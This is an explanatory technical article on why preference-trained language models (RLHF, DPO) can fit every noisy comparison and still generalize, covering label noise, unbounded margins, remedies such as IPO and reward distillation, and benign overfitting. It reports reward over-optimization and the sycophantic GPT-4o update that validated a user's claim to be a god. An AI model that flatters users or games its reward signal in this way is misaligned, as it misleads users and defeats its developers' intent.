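# When overfitted preference training still generalizes, and what that means for alignment

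## Comparison data, preference training and what counts as overfitting

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of two responses is better. This stage usually comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses. People or another language model make the judgments. Each judgment is a comparison, made up of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the judge preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

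Developers use comparisons in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model on the comparisons to score responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

Engineers normally treat a perfect fit to the training data as a warning, because a model that has fitted every example, mistakes included, often does worse on new ones. They therefore keep some data out of training and stop when the loss on it starts to rise. Preference training does not always follow this pattern. After DPO, Zephyr, a chat model that a team at Hugging Face released in 2023, ranked the responses correctly in practically all of its training comparisons, and an automatic judge still scored its own responses higher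 than those of the model it started from. How surprising that is depends on what comparisons contain, what the training maximizes, and what "overfitting" and "generalization" mean, since people use both words in several senses.

### How people make comparisons, and how often they agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Other projects show annotators two responses at a time and ask for a graded answer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent judgments of each pair, from more than 6,400 annotators, on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better"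 for the other. Developers often reduce such grades to binary labels before training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that even early projects with an eight-point scale did this.

Language models now supply many of the labels. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. AI judges are consistent, but their errors tend to run in the same direction.

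InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs and AI annotators on more than 90%.

Agreement rates give a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose that every pair has one better response and that each labeler independently picks it with probability $p$. Two labelers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so an agreement rate of 72.6% puts $p$ at about 0.84. Under these simplified assumptions, about one label in six is wrong, and a model that fits all of its training labels has fitted the wrong ones too.

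Some studies have found lower agreement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Wu also secretly swapped some of their choices before asking them to justify what they had picked, and they missed 91% of the 200 swaps. People are also inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a tiny sample, but one would expect judgments to be less consistent when the responses are close in quality.

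Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that may be wrong. It flagged 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, which comes from online forums. The higher figures probably reflect how hard the labels are to predict as much as how many are wrong, since SHP would be almost useless if nearly half its labels were wrong.

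Published agreement figures also depend heavily on which data researchers remove before calculating them. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, calculated after they removed outlying judgments and pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept every annotation in two other datasets and got 0.268 and 0.389.

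Much of this disagreement is not error. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some annotators may also have no preference and answer because the task requires it. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

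A label that another judge would have reversed is statistical noise in training, whether it came from a mistake, a difference in taste or indifference. The cause matters for alignment, because averaging out mistakes loses nothing, while averaging out a minority's considered view favors the majority.

### From labels to training objectives

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

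$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

To train a reward model, developers put a network $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, in place of the hidden score and minimize

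$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, and the logarithm is natural. The difference inside $\sigma$ is the reward margin.

Suppose a pair has a margin of 2. The reward model gives the recorded label a probability of $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, so the loss is $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$. If the annotator had marked the other response by mistake, the scores would be the same but the margin would be −2, the label's probability 0.119, and the loss 2.127. At a margin of 0, the loss would be 0.693. A confident prediction therefore lowers the loss a little when it agrees with the label and raises it much more when it disagrees, and the loss from disagreement keeps growing roughly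 linearly with the size of the margin.

In the second stage of RLHF, developers train the language model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own responses, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model from which training began. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the trained model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The penalty is meant to keep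 the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to merge the two stages. For any reward $r$, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective has a known form: it multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Solving that formula for the reward gives

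$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of a response's probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. Putting the difference between the two rewards into the reward-model loss then gives the DPO loss:

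$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The language model now also serves as a reward model, and a response's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since the start of training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens (word pieces), a shift of roughly 10% per token over 200 tokens is enough to produce this change.

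### Three ways to score the result

Reward accuracy is the share of comparisons on which the reward margin is positive. Ranking accuracy is the share on which the language model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. For a DPO model the two sound alike, but they can disagree on the same pair. The probabilities in this example are far larger than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple:

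| Response | Reference model | After DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Rejected | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

The chosen response has become three times as probable and the rejected one less probable, so the margin is positive ($0.1 \times \log 5 = 0.16$ with $\beta = 0.1$) and the pair counts as correct under reward accuracy. But the model is still twice as likely to write the rejected response, so the pair counts as wrong under ranking accuracy.

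This happens often in practice. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of four well-known preference-trained models on one validation set and got 40% to 42%, which is below chance. Part of the shortfall comes from length, since longer texts have lower probabilities and chosen responses are usually longer. Correcting for length raised the figures only to 53% or 54%. So when developers report that a DPO model fits all of its training comparisons, they mean reward accuracy.

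Win rate measures how often a judge prefers the model's own responses to a fixed opponent's responses to the same prompts. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, for example, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. The two accuracies are instead measured on texts that somebody else chose in advance, and the model might never write anything like them.

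Reward accuracy is also a coarse measure. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing a share of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average margin was more sensitive. It halved with about 16% of labels reversed for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. The effect also depended on which labels were reversed. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact. This is a problem because human judges are least reliable on close pairs.

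### Four things called overfitting, and one that is different

In its simplest sense, overfitting is a gap between training and held-out results. A reward model that orders 100% of its training pairs correctly and 70% of its held-out pairs has a gap of 30 percentage points. With labels as noisy as InstructGPT's, a model that fits every training label will have some gap, because even a perfect judge of quality would match only about 84% of new labels under the simple assumptions above.

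Validation loss can rise during training without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a model orders seven of ten held-out pairs correctly and three incorrectly, each by a margin of 2. The average loss is 0.727. If every margin doubles, accuracy stays at 70%, but the average loss rises to 1.218. A real case comes from InstructGPT's SFT stage, which trained on example responses rather than comparisons. Validation loss began to rise after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because further training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

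Interpolation means fitting every training label, including the wrong ones. A reward model or DPO model interpolates when its reward accuracy on the training set is 100%. That alone does not determine how accurate the model will be on new pairs.

Verbatim memorization means that a model can reproduce a training text word for word. This is different from interpolating the training labels. A standard reward model can interpolate thousands of labels, but it outputs only a single number, so it can't reproduce a sentence. A DPO model can also interpolate the labels while giving the chosen responses such low probabilities that it would almost never generate them.

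Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting by what the two diverging measurements measure. In overfitting, both measure the same task on different data, and the model does well on its training data and worse on the rest. In over-optimization, the model gets better at the stand-in objective, such as the reward model's score, even on new prompts, while the true goal gets worse. A typical result is long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. More data from the same judges can cure overfitting, but it will not cure over-optimization if the judges like long, confident answers.

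### Three things called generalization

A model can generalize by predicting labels on new pairs. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with new labelers as well as new prompts. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unfamiliar labelers and 72.4% on the familiar ones, which is close to how often the labelers agreed with each other.

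A model can also generalize by writing better responses to new prompts, which win rate measures. A model that predicts preference labels well may still write poor responses. Zephyr suggests that a model's responses can improve even while its validation loss on comparisons rises.

The most demanding sense is acting on the intended values in new situations. Here the labels themselves may be the problem. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". A model could have learned to predict the training labelers' choices perfectly, even on new pairs, and still have learned the wrong priority.

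OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how far this sense can differ from the other two. As Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, the training used a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in trials. Some expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and released the update on April 25. The model validated nearly anything, including one user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet", and OpenAI withdrew it three days later.

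## Why fitting every comparison pushes rewards toward infinity

Reward models and DPO models train on the same logistic loss. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering that loss forever by widening its margins.

For one pair with margin $m$, the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ falls from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Its slope, $-1/(1+e^{m})$, approaches zero as $m$ grows but never reaches it, so no finite margin minimizes the loss.

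The same holds for a whole dataset. Suppose a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, so every margin is positive. Doubling all its scores doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. With repeated doubling, the total loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss.

A single pair that the model can't rank correctly would stop the rewards from growing forever, because the loss on that pair would grow with the scores and eventually outweigh the gains on the other pairs. Conflicting labels have the same effect. If three annotators prefer response A and one prefers B, no scores fit all four labels, and the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, where the model predicts a 75% chance that A is preferred. But most preference datasets hold one label per pair, and developers who collect several judgments often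 merge them into one, so a large network can fit every label.

### What happens to the direction while the scores grow

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out where training leads in this situation. Its main theorem covers linear predictors. A reward model is one if developers freeze the network and train only its last layer. Its score is then $w \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response and $w$ is a list of weights. The margin is $w \cdot \big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$. The data are separable if some $w$ makes every margin positive.

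On separable data, gradient descent with a small enough step size gives weights after $t$ steps of the form

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \delta(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\delta(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights therefore grow without limit, roughly in proportion to $\log t$, and their direction converges to that of $\hat{w}$.

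Once margins are large, a pair's contribution to an update is roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin, so a pair with a margin of 5 contributes about 148 times as much as one with a margin of 10. Late in training, the pairs with the narrowest margins therefore supply nearly all of the gradient, and the weights turn in the direction that widens those margins.

The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the weights' distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold while the distance only halves. Training can therefore keep changing a model long after its training loss is close to zero.

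The direction of the weights determines which pairs the model ranks correctly, and their length determines how confident it is. Soudry and colleagues proved that if the maximum-margin solution misranks even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as $\log t$, though the error rate may fall at the same time. In an image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs (passes through the data) 50 and 4,000, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advised using the error rate to decide when to stop training and ignoring the loss.

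Only part of this carries over to language models. The theorem covers linear models and some special cases of deeper networks. It also depends on the optimizer. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, fitted all the data but did not approach the maximum-margin solution. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, for a few epochs at most. The shape of the loss matters too, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines which losses lead to the maximum-margin solution and how fast. The claim that margins grow needs far fewer assumptions than the claim about direction, because it follows from the loss having no finite minimum.

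Wrong labels make the scores grow faster, because annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, and fitting those pairs takes large weights. A margin can't exceed the length of $w$ times the distance between the two representations, so $w$ must be large when the responses are nearly identical. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that such pairs also receive weak updates, because the last layer's gradient is proportional to that distance. The theory of benign overfitting addresses whether fitting the wrong labels harms predictions on other pairs.

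### Rising loss at constant accuracy

In the earlier ten-pair example, doubling the margins raised the loss while accuracy stayed at 70%. More generally, if a reward model ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly and all its margins have the same size $m$, the mean loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.3\,m$$

The second term is the cost of the wrong rankings.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Size of margins | Model's stated confidence | Mean loss |
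|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 70 of 100 | 1 | 73% | 0.61 |
| 70 of 100 | 5 | 99.3% | 1.51 |
| 75 of 100 | 5 | 99.3% | 1.26 |

With margins of 1, the model gives the response it ranks higher a 73% chance of being preferred and is right 70% of the time, so it is nearly perfectly calibrated. Increasing the margins to 5 raises that probability to 99.3% but leaves accuracy at 70%. Once margins pass about 1.8, the model's loss is higher than if it gave each response in every pair a 50% chance.

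The last row resembles the CIFAR-10 result. A model with 75 correct rankings and margins of 5 has twice the loss of one with 70 correct rankings and margins of 1. The first model is better at choosing the better of two responses but much worse at estimating how likely a judge is to agree.

### How a single label cancels the KL penalty

In DPO the scores are probability ratios, so infinite scores give some responses a probability of zero. The KL penalty, of strength $\beta$, is supposed to prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed why it can fail in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

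Take two responses $y$ and $y'$ to one prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that a judge prefers $y$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between their rewards is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective, the formula behind DPO then gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

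If 80% of judges prefer $y$, then $p/(1-p)$ is 4. With $\beta = 10$ the odds of $y$ against $y'$ grow by 15%, with $\beta = 1$ they grow fourfold, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they grow by a factor of about a million. So $\beta$ has a strong effect as long as $p$ is below 1. At $p = 1$, $p/(1-p)$ is infinite and so is any positive power of it, so the optimal policy never writes $y'$, whatever the value of $\beta$.

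Few preferences are unanimous, but a dataset with one label per pair makes them all look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer $y$ to another response, a single annotator's label will give $y$ a 100% win rate four times out of five, and will give the worse response a 100% win rate the rest of the time.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) proves a version of this for whole datasets. The proof assumes that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each response's probability separately. Every minimum of the DPO loss then has infinite margins, for any $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ can slow the margins' growth but doesn't limit it. The result also allows the chosen responses to become very improbable, which happens in practice. Real networks can't adjust every response separately, because changing one response's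 probability also changes the probabilities of similar responses. But they have far more parameters than there are comparisons, so the assumption may be closer to the truth than it looks.

RLHF has the same optimum in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is safer in practice because developers regularize their reward models, which therefore underfit the labels and give finite scores, so the KL penalty works as intended. DPO has no separate reward model and loses this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes the same point and warns that DPO may converge to a model that always gives the same response to a prompt. These arguments describe training run to convergence, and DPO runs usually stop long before that. How far a real model moves from its starting point depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs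 as well as on $\beta$.

### One unlucky comparison among a thousand

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) reduced the problem to a three-armed bandit, in which a learner chooses among three options, or "arms", with unknown rewards. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a reward of 0. Judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so they prefer arm 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons between arms 1 and 2, but only one between arms 1 and 3.

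About 730 of the thousand comparisons favor arm 1 and 270 favor arm 2. Because these labels conflict, the best fit is a finite margin close to the true value of 1. The lone comparison between arms 1 and 3 has no conflicting label, so the fitted reward puts the winner infinitely far above the loser. With probability 0.73 the winner is arm 1, which gives the right ranking but too much confidence in it. If arm 3 wins instead, which happens with probability 0.27, a policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks arm 3 every time and earns nothing.

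In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, the number of times the rare comparison occurs is random. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-armed problem in which the loss on new comparisons exceeds any chosen bound with a probability of at least 0.09. This probability rises with the number of arms. With ten rare arms, each compared once with arm 1, at least one will beat arm 1 about 96% of the time.

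Most responses in a language model's training data are like arm 3 in that they appear in only one comparison. But the analogy exaggerates the danger, because a network that has learned from thousands of similar responses, unlike a table of three separate scores, can partly discount a single odd label. The analogy applies best to unusual responses that resemble little else in the data.

The bandit example also shows why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent changes each arm's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about 460 for arm 1 and at most 1 for arm 3, so arm 1 leads even when the lone label is wrong. Arm 3 overtakes arm 1 only if training continues for long enough.

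Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each epoch, it replaces each label by a weighted average of its old value and the model's current prediction:

$$\text{new label} = (1-\gamma)\times\text{old label} + \gamma\times\sigma(\text{margin})$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.7 in their language experiments. If the label is 1 and the model gives it a probability of 55% after the first epoch, the new label is 0.685. If the model already gives it 95%, because many other comparisons support the same ranking, the new label is 0.965. Labels with little support move toward 50% before the model has fitted them. But in their analysis, the labels and margins stop changing only when every label is 50% and every margin is zero, so the method relies on stopping training at a reasonable time.

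To test smoothing, Zhu and colleagues relabeled responses from HH-RLHF using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which stood in for the truth, and trained smaller reward models on the new labels. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, while with smoothing it kept falling until it leveled off. When they trained a language model against the ordinary reward model, its true score began to drop after a few thousand steps, but it kept rising with the smoothed one. The test favored smoothing because random draws were the only source of error in the labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute to the problem, and smoothing would do little about an error that most annotators share. They also went back to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which may account for some of the steady improvement.

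### Changing the loss so that margins stop growing

Other remedies put the loss's minimum at finite rewards from the start. The simplest, label smoothing, replaces a label of 100% with, say, 90%, so that the loss is lowest when the model predicts 90%. Xie and colleagues trained two reward models on 80,000 comparisons and tested their accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known answers. Label smoothing lowered average accuracy from 72.25% to 69.95% for one model and from 75.24% to 74.39% for the other. A penalty on large scores, tried on the first model, made practically no difference (72.23%). Accuracy is arguably the wrong test for methods meant to reduce overconfidence. Xie and colleagues got their best results, 73.57% and 76.96%, by giving more weight to pairs with similar representations. That change leaves the minimum at infinity, so rankings can improve without a finite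 minimum.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, goes back to the objective. RLHF in effect rewards a response by the logarithm of its odds of winning, which has no upper limit. IPO rewards it by its probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

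This turns a classification problem into a regression problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that classification of separable data has no finite solution, unlike regression. In IPO, the loss rises again once the margin passes its target, and $\beta$ still has an effect even if every label is certain. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin reaches its target when the odds of the chosen response have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' synthetic bandit experiment, while IPO did not.

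Fisch and colleagues found that, under IPO, adding evidence for a preference can shrink the gap in scores. Suppose C beats B and B beats A. Adding a comparison in which C beats A should make C's lead over A more certain, but it shrinks the gap between their scores by a third, because IPO sets the same target gap for all three pairs.

Their own method, reward distillation, sets a different target margin for each pair. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train the language model so that its DPO margin matches the reward model's. They tested this on summaries of online posts, using training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Where it won half the time or less, all the distilled versions beat both DPO and IPO, and a version with several reward models generally did best. The gains were smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added length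 bias. There, an AI judge preferred the distilled models to the SFT model in 65.6% of cases with one reward model and 65.8% with several, against 64.2% for DPO. Distillation also moves the push toward infinite margins to the reward model, which trains on the logistic loss too and has finite margins because its training stops.

Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, proposed a loss of the form $-m e^{-m}$, which is lowest at a margin of 1 and flattens out beyond it. With GPT-4 as judge, models trained with this loss beat DPO models in 56.5% of comparisons for one base model and 53.7% for another. The loss also contains a second term that limits how far the rejected response's probability falls, so the finite margin may not explain all of the improvement. At a margin of −5, the loss's slope is about 890 times the steepest slope of the logistic loss,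 which could make it sensitive to wrong labels. In the same experiments, ordinary DPO beat the SFT models in more than 91% of comparisons, so a loss with no finite minimum can still produce large improvements.

A Bayesian approach treats the preference probability itself as uncertain. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) built a reward model that infers which standard to apply from sample comparisons in its prompt. For each new pair, it outputs a distribution over the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response. A KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ keeps this distribution near a uniform prior, in which all probabilities are equally likely. The paper proves that the loss on each pair then has a single minimum, at finite parameter values. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the predicted probability at that minimum is 11/12, the share of votes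 the chosen response would get if ten judges voted for it and one extra vote were added to each side.

To test calibration, Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the sample comparisons and checked whether the model's choices shifted by the same share. With 32 samples, the average discrepancy was 0.26 for the logistic loss and 0.10 for their full method, which includes a prior whose weight decreases as samples accumulate. Without the prior, their method's discrepancy was 0.25, so the improvement came from the prior.

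The finite targets vary widely:

| Loss | Margin at which a pair's loss is lowest | Predicted probability there |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (reward model or DPO) | infinite | 100% |
| Label smoothing to 90% | 2.20 | 90% |
| IPO | 0.5 | 62% |
| Reward distillation | the reward model's margin | varies |
| Tan's loss | 1 | 73% |
| Hong and colleagues' loss, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2.40 | 92% |

Apart from reward distillation, these methods use the same target for obvious choices and close calls. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for this, because a margin of 0.5 is too large for pairs on which judges are nearly split and too small for pairs on which they nearly all agree. A uniform target limits overconfidence but doesn't recover how strongly people prefer one response to the other. One label per pair doesn't contain that information, so it has to come from similar pairs or more annotators.

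### Reading a rising validation loss

A rise in validation loss can mean overconfidence, more wrong rankings or both. The model with 70 correct rankings out of 100 and margins of 1 has a loss of 0.61. Its loss rises to 0.71 if its margins grow to about 1.9 and its rankings stay the same, or if its margins stay at 1 and it ranks only 60 pairs correctly. Accuracy distinguishes the two cases, and so does dividing all the margins by the constant that gives the lowest validation loss, which brings the overconfident model back to 0.61 but the model with worse rankings down only to 0.67.

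## Benign overfitting: when memorizing noisy labels does little harm

Under some conditions, a model that has fitted wrong labels hardly repeats those errors on new pairs. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts new data almost as well as the best possible model. Theorists understand this best in linear regression. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when it happens there.

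### How a linear model hides an error

In linear regression, each input $x$ is a list of features, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If there are more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit every label exactly. Bartlett and colleagues studied the shortest such weight vector, called the minimum-norm interpolator. Gradient descent finds it if all the weights start at zero.

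Suppose that each input has a few strong features and 100,000 weak ones, each of which is +0.01 or −0.01 at random. One training label is too high by 1. To fit this error, the minimum-norm solution moves each weak weight by 0.001 in the direction of its feature's sign. On that training example, the 100,000 contributions of 0.00001 all have the same sign and add up to 1. On a new input, about half of them are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel, and memorizing the error typically changes the prediction by only about 0.003.

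With 1,000 training examples whose errors are independent, each error adds about $0.003^2$, or 0.00001, times its square to the expected squared error on a new input. Together they add about $0.01\,\sigma^2$. With only 2,000 weak features of the same total variance, their contributions cancel less well, and the errors add about $0.5\,\sigma^2$. The noise does little harm when it is spread over many directions in which new inputs vary little.

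### The theorem and its two effective ranks

Real features differ in strength and are often correlated. The theorem therefore works with uncorrelated directions in feature space and with the variance of the inputs along each one, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. After setting aside the $k$ strongest directions, it measures the rest by two effective ranks:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

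If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions, and unequal variances lower them. For example, if 1,000 out of 100,000 directions carry half the variance, $R_k$ is only about 4,000.

The first rank, $r_k$, determines where the strong directions end. The theorem takes the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least $bn$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is a constant greater than 1 that the theorem leaves unspecified. The second rank, $R_k$, measures how thinly the noise can spread over the other directions. Up to constant factors, the cost of fitting the noise is then

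$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R_k}\right)$$

The term $k/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k$ weights from $n$ noisy examples. The term $n/R_k$ is the error from hiding the noise, as in the example above. Bartlett and colleagues proved both an upper and a lower bound of this form, so a large value means that memorizing the noise does real harm.

| Examples | Strong directions | Equal weak directions | $k/n$ | $n/R_k$ | Cost as a share of $\sigma^2$ |
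|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The second row is only a rough estimate, because with 2,000 weak directions $r_k$ is just $2n$, and the formula applies only if $b$ is 2 or less. For normally distributed inputs with $p$ equal weak directions, the error added by hiding the noise is exactly $n/(p-n-1)$. This gives 0.01 for 100,000 directions and 1.0 for 2,000, and the latter is twice the formula's value.

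The weak directions must also have little total variance, because otherwise the model also uses them to fit the signal. In the example, their variances add up to 10, which is small compared with the number of examples, 1,000, so the weights on strong features of variance 1 shrink by about 1%. If each weak feature were ±0.1, the total would be 1,000 and those weights would shrink by half.

Benign overfitting therefore needs many weak directions of similar strength, whose total strength is small. These conditions are hard to satisfy together when there are infinitely many directions and the distribution of inputs is fixed. For instance, if $\lambda_k$ falls like $1/(k^{\alpha}\log^{\beta} k)$, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. The conditions are much easier to satisfy in a space with finitely many dimensions, provided there are far more dimensions than examples.

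### From noisy numbers to flipped labels

A comparison has only two possible labels, so a wrong label is a flipped one. Noise does less harm in classification than in regression, because it matters only if it changes the sign of a prediction.

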